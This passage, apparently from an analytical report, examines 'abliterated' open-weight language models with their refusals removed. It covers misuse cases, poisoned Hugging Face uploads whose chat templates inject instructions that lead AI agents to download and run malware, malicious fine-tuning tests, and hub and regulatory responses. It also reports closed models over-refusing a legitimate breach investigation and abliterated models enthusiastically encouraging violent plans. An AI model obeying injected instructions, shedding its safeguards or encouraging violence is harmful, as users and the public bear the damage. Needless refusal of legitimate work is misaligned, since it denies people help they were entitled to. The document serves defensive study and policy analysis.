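According to LBC, a self-described National Socialist removed a model's safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price chosen for its meaning to neo-Nazis. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, fears that such a chatbot could coach a vulnerable teenager. The case is not evidence that any customer carried out an attack.

NPR collected several other cases, which WXXI News republished. Several accounts on X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. In a pro-Islamic State chat room, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists*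 (2026) describes this last exchange as alleged. The "uncensored" model could have been abliterated, fine-tuned or simply one that refused very little.

To find uncensored models behind commercial services, Lin and colleagues examined 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored text generation, and confirmed that 52 of them used such models. They describe much of this activity as malicious, but their category is broad. Thirty-seven of the 52 sites offered adult role-play, which is often legal, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

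One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Journalists had reported that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones. The researchers traced its two renamed uncensored models to the Dolphin series, whose makers used fine-tuning rather than abliteration.

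Abliteration seems to have played a small part in these services. Their most common uncensored model, offered by 18 of the 52, dates from 2023, before abliteration existed. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings. Some advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Its seller claimed that it used GPT-J-6B, an early base model that never had refusal training. In the whole collection, the researchers attributed 1,620 models to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging and 548 to abliteration. Another 8,647 were compressed copies, and the total also includes ordinary base models without safeguards. The data end in July 2025, before Heretic made abliteration much easier, so the proportions may have changed since.

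Many people also run open-weight models on servers that strangers can reach over the internet. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 293-day study of such servers by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. The companies found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's safeguards. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed. The prompts suggest what some operators intended, but they don't show that anyone was harmed.

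By late 2026 some uploaders were openly advertising abliterated models for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives examples, including one whose makers claim it produced working ransomware in their tests. Such claims help attract downloads, so uploaders have a reason to exaggerate.

### Malware in "uncensored" uploads

Some criminals target the people who download these models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five contained malware or hidden instructions to install it, and their uploaders had advertised all five as uncensored.

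In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows program to the end of the GGUF file. Software that runs these models ignores anything after the weights, so the model worked normally. The attacker later changed the chat template, which adds text to each conversation before the model reads it. The new template added an instruction to begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, the program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It could infect a computer only if the user ran the command.

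The other three repositories targeted AI agents that can run commands on a user's computer. When a message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction to download and run a script. If the agent followed the instruction, the attack could work without the user copying anything.

Düzgün's title presents the five models' 2,428 downloads as victims, although the article says that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two models containing the program had 1,946 of those downloads, but the attacker changed their templates only on the day of the scan. Earlier downloads contained the program but not the instruction to start it, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The number of infected computers is therefore probably much lower than 2,428.

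An attacker can add a program to any GGUF file, so abliteration did not create this weakness. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an earlier campaign in which attackers imitated an official OpenAI model. They also used six other repositories, only one of which had "uncensored" in its name. But uncensored models may be particularly good bait, because the original developer doesn't offer them and people who want one have to trust a stranger's file or make their own.

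### Why proof of harm is scarce

To show that an abliterated model made a crime possible, investigators would have to establish that the offender used one, that its answer was correct and contributed to the crime, and that the offender could not easily have got the same help elsewhere. None of the cases above meets all these conditions.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They should not count as evidence against abliterated models, because three months later the organisation still knew of only one extremist chatbot built on an edited model. WXXI News notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence. A link to an attack also doesn't mean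 the attack would have failed without AI.

The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that abliterated models are harmless. A company that hosts a chatbot can keep records of conversations and give them to the police, but no company has a record of what someone asks a model on a private laptop. Investigators may never learn what was asked unless they seize the computer. Hadley adds that prosecutions concern conduct from months or years earlier. Abliterated models became easy to make only in late 2025, so some cases may not have reached a court yet.

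### Legitimate uses

Defenders often need the same information as attackers. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Carleo and colleagues used abliterated models to make training examples for software that detects security flaws.

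Ordinary refusals can hinder urgent work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but they misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused. It used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face cited this case to CBS News to argue that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". He did not say that the Chinese models were abliterated, so the case is better evidence that over-refusal causes problems than that abliteration is needed.

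Over-refusal also hinders more ordinary work. A novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a nurse may ask about a lethal dose in order to avoid it. Young's tests showed that abliteration usually reduces such refusals. Lin and colleagues' collection included 390 models covering medical advice and anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models are more likely to refuse. The researchers also found 229 programs on GitHub that use uncensored models, and classified 14 of them as malicious. Most of the others had harmless purposes, such as document processing and voice assistance.

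Some people want to remove political censorship, particularly from Chinese models. The search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and Lin and colleagues list the result among the most-liked uncensored models. Abliteration can also help when a model refuses a political question. It is less useful when the model answers with an official line, because there may be no refusal to remove. For example, as mentioned earlier, Ko found that a bias about Taiwan survived abliteration.

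Researchers also need abliterated models to test whether safety training survives tampering and to study what else the refusal direction affects. But they can usually make their own, so this use does not depend on public uploads.

### Concentrated control and active encouragement

Weidmann defended Heretic by arguing that a few companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. He told NPR that their control created a "stifling intellectual climate", and told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

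His argument is strongest for subjects on which people reasonably disagree, such as politics, sex and drugs. A company's rules on these subjects may reflect its commercial interests or government demands, and users often can't see how the company chose them. The argument is weaker for instructions on making explosives, which many countries restrict by law. It also assumes that open models will be good enough to matter, which would make it more important that they refuse to help with crime.

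Alice's main concern is that anyone can now download a state-of-the-art model and, in Schwartz's words, "use it for great things and terrible things". Alice's own test partly supports this, since the edited models complied with almost every request, but it does not show that the answers would help a criminal succeed.

NCITE's Hunter worries more about how the models respond than about the information they provide. In demonstrations, he has seen abliterated models react to plans for violence with cheerful enthusiasm, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Tech Against Terrorism observed the same tone when its testers asked for help with a fake charity for a terrorist organisation. An abliterated Llama 3.1 8B replied, "A clever and concerning plan!", while the unedited model refused to help.

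Weidmann's comparison with a search engine doesn't address Hunter's concern, because a search engine doesn't give users that kind of encouragement. But Hunter's evidence comes from demonstrations, and nobody has measured whether this kind of enthusiasm makes people more likely to act. Chatbots with safeguards can also flatter and encourage users, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025. Andy Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host these models.

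### Edited models and their alternatives

An edited model can provide dangerous help and still add little danger if the same person could easily get that help elsewhere. Its marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 3% chance of success using search engines and ordinary chatbots, and a 4% chance using an abliterated model as well. The marginal risk is one percentage point, even if the attacker used the abliterated model at every step. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real crime, but comparing the model's help with what is available elsewhere shows where the difference is likely to be large or small.

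In a July 2026 pilot of 27 models, Tech Against Terrorism tried to test the common objection that dangerous information is already online. It had an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each prompt, and graded how much the model's answer added. Hadley reports that 15 of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was available online. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

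This is some evidence that language models can offer more than search. But only two of the 27 models were abliterated, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safeguards. The pilot is therefore better evidence of the risk of chatbots in general than of the extra risk of removing refusal. It also graded text and did not test whether anyone could use the instructions successfully.

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of ability has stopped more mass-casualty attacks than a lack of motivation, and that AI may narrow the gap between attackers' motivation and their ability. Hadley cites other terrorism researchers who expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley replies that an abliterated model on private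 hardware fits this description almost perfectly. This is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt such models, but it doesn't show how much more they could achieve with them.

Lermen and colleagues showed that anyone able to fine-tune a model can cheaply remove its refusals without abliteration. Abliteration therefore changes little for a skilled and determined group. It makes more difference to people without the skill or patience to fine-tune, especially if they can download a model that has already been abliterated. No one knows how many such people there are or what proportion of them want to cause serious harm.

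Users can sometimes get help from a closed model just by giving a plausible excuse. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that models in its pilot complied with 17% of requests from users who stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests from users who claimed to be researchers. Most of these models were open-weight, but the organisation found that whether a model was open or closed did not explain how well it did. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes a separate test of mainstream chatbots in which the most cautious, Claude, refused to provide actionable help in 49 of 72 cases.

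For a single question of moderate severity, an abliterated model may be little more useful than a chatbot with safeguards, but the difference is probably larger when someone needs help over weeks or months. A person who uses a hosted chatbot has to disguise each request, and the provider may notice a pattern and close the account. An abliterated model answers plainly every time, and nobody else sees the conversation. The difference should also be larger for subjects that closed models refuse reliably. In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms.

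### How far open models trail the frontier

These comparisons depend on the capability gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap were several years, a jailbroken closed model would often be more useful to an attacker than a fully compliant open one.

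Removing the safeguards adds very little to this delay. Tech Against Terrorism found that abliterated versions of popular models appear less than three days after release, and that purported abliterated copies of one Alibaba model appeared within a day. So if a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, an open model might have it by May, and a copy that no longer refuses might be available the same week.

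In cybersecurity, those months give defenders some time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers have open models of similar strength. Security researchers told NPR that companies doing this may keep an advantage. The benefit depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Up-to-date browsers usually have fixes for known flaws, but many people and organisations update late. A delay helps less against weapons, because defenders can't fix the human body's vulnerability to a toxin the way they fix software.

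Abliteration isn't always important, even when the lag is short. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while it was still available only as a hosted service. On a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Hadley notes that its safeguards did not stop it at all from attempting to develop exploits. An attacker therefore had little refusal to remove for that task, and the main change in risk came from releasing the weights.

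The most capable open models are also too large for most people to run. Hadley discusses a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. The lag is therefore longer for someone with a laptop than for a criminal group that can rent servers, unless a hosted service offers an edited version of the large model.

As companies put stronger restrictions on their most capable closed models, edited open models may become a more attractive alternative, even if they remain as far behind closed models as they are now. A test of what abliterated models can do may be out of date within months. Llama 3.1 8B, the best-known example in the October benchmark, is a small model from 2024, so its answers are a poor guide to what an edited copy of a leading 2026 model could provide.

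## What can developers, hosting platforms and governments do?

Usually, a developer releases a model, someone abliterates it and uploads the edited copy to a hub, and other people download that copy or use it through a hosting company. Each step leaves fewer ways to intervene. The developer can decide not to release the model, but once someone has downloaded a copy to a private computer, nobody else can control it.

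### Testing a model without its refusals

Developers of open models have often estimated a model's possible harm from how often it refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

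The group assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. This attacker is far more capable than someone with an abliteration tool. The group removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The group then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking competitions in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

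The released model refused to answer a biology test's long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. The fine-tuned version, with refusals removed, beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released model could not have measured its knowledge of the subject. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the group had trained it specifically for that.

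Removing gpt-oss's refusals made no difference on the cybersecurity tasks because it had never refused them. The extra training raised its score on professional-level competitions slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither the original nor the fine-tuned version completed an attack without hints.

The group compared these results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On average, it matched o3 in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that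 the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The group did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But the tests may also understate what gpt-oss could be trained to do, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and the group did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. An attacker can also wait for better methods, because the weights will still be available in five years.

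METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High risk in biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see how OpenAI tested the model but can't tell what result would have stopped the release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

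Comparing each new model only with those already available can also let risk build up over successive releases. If developers may release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points without breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

The reassuring result also applies only to gpt-oss, a model from 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated 32-step attack, whereas gpt-oss had failed much simpler exercises. The tests differ, but developers can't rely on last year's finding that open models are too weak to matter.

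### What other developers disclosed in 2026

Public statements by other large developers are much less detailed. Google calls abliteration a challenge for all open models and says it evaluates its own before launch. According to The Irish Times, a person close to Meta said that the company assesses its open models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and does not release versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Meta told CBS News that the risk assessment of Llama 3.1 included an adversarial simulation. None of these statements includes results or makes clear whether the company tested copies with their refusals removed.

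Google's point is correct, but it creates a problem for a policy like Meta's. If anyone can remove the refusals from any open model, refusal training should not count as a sufficient mitigation against a catastrophic risk. Data filtering and tamper-resistant training could count to the extent that they survive an attack. Meta's use policy forbids harmful uses, which may give the company legal grounds to act against a user it can identify, but the policy can't prevent those uses.

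*Guardrails Under Test* raises the question of whether a developer should release a model that has dangerous abilities and no robust guardrails. The developer could instead offer it only as a hosted service, or publish a weaker model. Testing the model without refusals just before release gives the developer a basis for this choice while it is still open. Such testing can't affect models already released, or those of a competitor that sets a different limit.

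### Hugging Face's content policy

Once the weights are public, the hosting platform is the next organisation that can intervene. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record kept by a service that tracks websites' terms, reproduces part of Hugging Face's content policy as it stood in May 2026. The policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code".

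These clauses clearly cover a model trained to write ransomware, but they fit abliterated models less well. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to write malicious code, but also more willing to discuss a novelist's murder plot, and the person who made the edit may have wanted only the second. Whether a file breaks the rule could therefore depend on what the uploader intended.

Another clause depends less on intent. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that users take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, so read literally, the clause could rule out most abliterated models unless the uploader added some other protection. But ConductAtlas labels it a duty for Australian users, so it may not bind uploaders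 elsewhere.

When the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers several responses short of removal. It can make the model less visible in feeds and trending lists, ask the uploader to make it private, or gate it so that users must request access or accept conditions before downloading the files. It can also disable access altogether.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, without that phrase in its name, to anyone who accepted its conditions. If the name was the reason for the removal, an uploader can comply by choosing a blander one. But models that other uploaders openly marketed for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed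 one and left the others.

Hugging Face has enforced even its clear rules inconsistently. Its policy forbids sexual deepfakes of real people, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The site hosts over three million models and can't inspect each one by hand, so the inconsistency may come partly from which models people report.

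GitHub, which hosts the code of abliteration tools, faces a similar question and gives more weight to research. It allows security code that could be used for attack or defence, reasoning that publishing it has educational value and helps defenders. It may restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse. For AI tools that can produce material such as extremist propaganda, GitHub examines the whole project, including how its makers configured and marketed it. This gives moderators more evidence than a name alone, but they still have to judge a general-purpose tool by its likely use.

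### Removal and the copies that remain

The strictest proposal for hubs is to ban abliterated models. In October, Tech Against Terrorism recommended that public repositories prohibit models with their safeguards removed. It does not want to end open-weight releases. When it launched its pilot benchmark in July, it called intervention in distribution and evaluation the proportionate response (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026).

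A ban would probably reduce casual use. In Sokhansanj's 2025 survey, five accounts received most downloads of altered models, so removing a few accounts could affect most users at first. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but said this differs from making models without safeguards freely available on a mass scale.

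How long the effect would last is less certain. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before removal, which also gave other users time to make copies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised an archiving effort on Discord and uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Heretic's developer was likewise preparing for a possible ban on abliterated models.

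The malware found in November shows that copies of a file can remain available after one platform removes it, even when nobody defends the content. Hugging Face had disabled all five infected repositories by 29 November. On that day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the files was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it showed 173 downloads. The German site identified the file by its SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Services that shared a list of these hashes could automatically block identical copies. However, changing a single byte changes the hash, so an abliterated model would no longer match after someone compressed it again.

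Hubs could also look for signs of the edit in a model's weights, which would help if uploaders stopped labelling their models. Weight orthogonalisation changes every column of a matrix by a multiple of the same direction. In the earlier toy example, the columns change by (1.2, 0, 1.6) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8), which are 2 and −1 times (0.6, 0, 0.8). A hub that holds the original model could subtract its weights from the upload's and check for this pattern. Quantisation would blur the pattern, and newer methods such as ARA may not produce it. Testing each suspicious upload with a set of harmful requests would work on more kinds of edit, but it would take more computing and would also flag models that never had refusal training.

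Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, rejected some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations as "incompatible with open research". He told CBS News that they fall outside what academics, open-source developers and other groups generally propose, and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many and said Hugging Face regularly acts against content that breaks its policy.

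Restricting these models would hinder research, but how much depends on the form of the restriction. Researchers can make their own abliterated models, but they can't study the ones the public downloads if those are removed. Young studied public copies and found that some refuse less than the best laboratory edits. Gating downloads could preserve researchers' access while slowing everyone else down, provided someone checks the applications. Requiring users only to accept a page of conditions does very little, and one approved user can upload the file elsewhere.

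Nvidia may soon have a say in what Hugging Face hosts. In September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chipmaker had agreed to buy the hub for $12.93 billion, and promised that it would remain open and support open-weight models "from every model builder". Lilly (2026) reported in *It's Official* that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance and that Huang also said Nvidia's resources could improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. These promises allow for either the present hosting policy or a stricter one, because the hub can support every builder without hosting every altered copy. Nvidia could afford to test many more uploads, but it also profits when people run open models on its chips, so it has little commercial reason to make them harder to get.

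### Companies that host edited models

A company that runs an abliterated model for its customers receives all their requests, so it can screen them with a classifier and check customers' identities. According to SC Media, Abliteration.ai launched without robust identity checks and leaves moderation to its customers. An optional filter helps a business that wants to control its employees or its own product, but a customer who wants harmful answers can leave it off.

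Misuse is rare, so most of the requests that mandatory screening flags may be harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged requests are dangerous. The error rate would probably be higher on a service for security professionals, because a legitimate test of a client's network can look just like an attack.

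Identity checks help because they give hosts information that the text of a request lacks. A host could require proof that a customer works for a security firm before allowing exploit development, while still blocking requests about biological weapons for everyone. Checks can't establish what someone intends, and criminals can use stolen identities, but the records would give investigators leads. Strict rules would also push some customers to download a model and run it themselves. Few people can do this with the largest models, so controls on hosts are likely to be most useful for those.

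### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and certain information public, are exempt from some documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

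The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Act can therefore impose duties on the original developer of a very large open model before release. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and suit how the provider releases the model.

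The EU AI Act hardly applies to people who edit a model after its release. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Abliteration uses much less compute than this threshold. The guidelines treat roughly 10²³ operations as the lower limit for a general-purpose model, so the lowest possible threshold is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²². Young's median run of ARA, one of the more demanding methods, took 81 minutes on one GPU. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is less than 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lowest threshold is almost 7,000 times higher, and the original method uses far less compute than ARA.

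Compute is a reasonable proxy for how much new ability a modification adds, and abliteration is trivial by that measure, but compute is a poor guide to how much safety a modification removes. A rule based on behaviour could apply when a modified model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original. But regulators would have to agree on a test, and the rule would also catch people who weaken refusal by accident, as ordinary fine-tuning can. It would also be difficult to enforce against a pseudonymous uploader outside the EU. Rules for hubs and hosting companies avoid this enforcement problem because these businesses can be identified and located.

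### The demonstrations to Congress

In April 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security showed members of both parties AI models without safeguards in a closed-door demonstration. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) describes an interactive session led by NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said afterwards that he found it frightening how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", according to WXXI News. In fact most abliterated models are free on a public website, which Congress could regulate directly. NCITE (2026) repeated the exercise for lawmakers in September, shortly before the 9/11 anniversary.

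On 29 April, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) announced a separate inquiry into the growing use of Chinese models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. One concern was that Chinese companies had copied abilities from other developers' models without permission.

Several AI bills followed during the year, but they address other problems, and public accounts of them don't connect them to the demonstration. The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would require companies to be able to shut down a system that escapes human control. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, are run as a service and earn at least $500 million a year. It exempts personal and non-commercial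 use. It doesn't cover downloaded models or small companies that host edited models.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides only for voluntary access.

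For open weights, the review before release is the valuable part of the bill, particularly if the agency tests copies with refusals removed. The effect of the provision on modifications would depend on how regulators define "substantial". A definition based on compute would miss abliteration, as the EU's does, while one based on behaviour could require thousands of hobbyists to submit their models for a 30-day review, when such models now appear within three days of the original. The bill was still before House committees in mid-November.

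Gottheimer's other proposal, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That might protect the government from flaws in those models, but it would not prevent anyone else from downloading an abliterated copy.

### International advice and protection outside the model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, commissioned by the British government, recommends that developers assess a model's potential for harm before release. According to WXXI News, it also notes that hubs can restrict models specifically trained for "harmful purposes". Abliterated models don't fit that description or Hugging Face's rule well, because most of their makers neither train them nor specify a harmful purpose. The report acknowledges that the same features can serve medicine or cause harm, and that it can be hard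 to tell legitimate users from malicious ones once the weights are public.

Some protections work whether an attacker's instructions came from an abliterated model, a jailbroken chatbot or a textbook. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, for example, and software companies can repair flaws faster. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and they call for more investment in making society resilient to biological and cyber threats. These measures are slow and expensive, and they do little about harms that need no materials or technical flaw, such as a chatbot encouraging an isolated person to commit violence.
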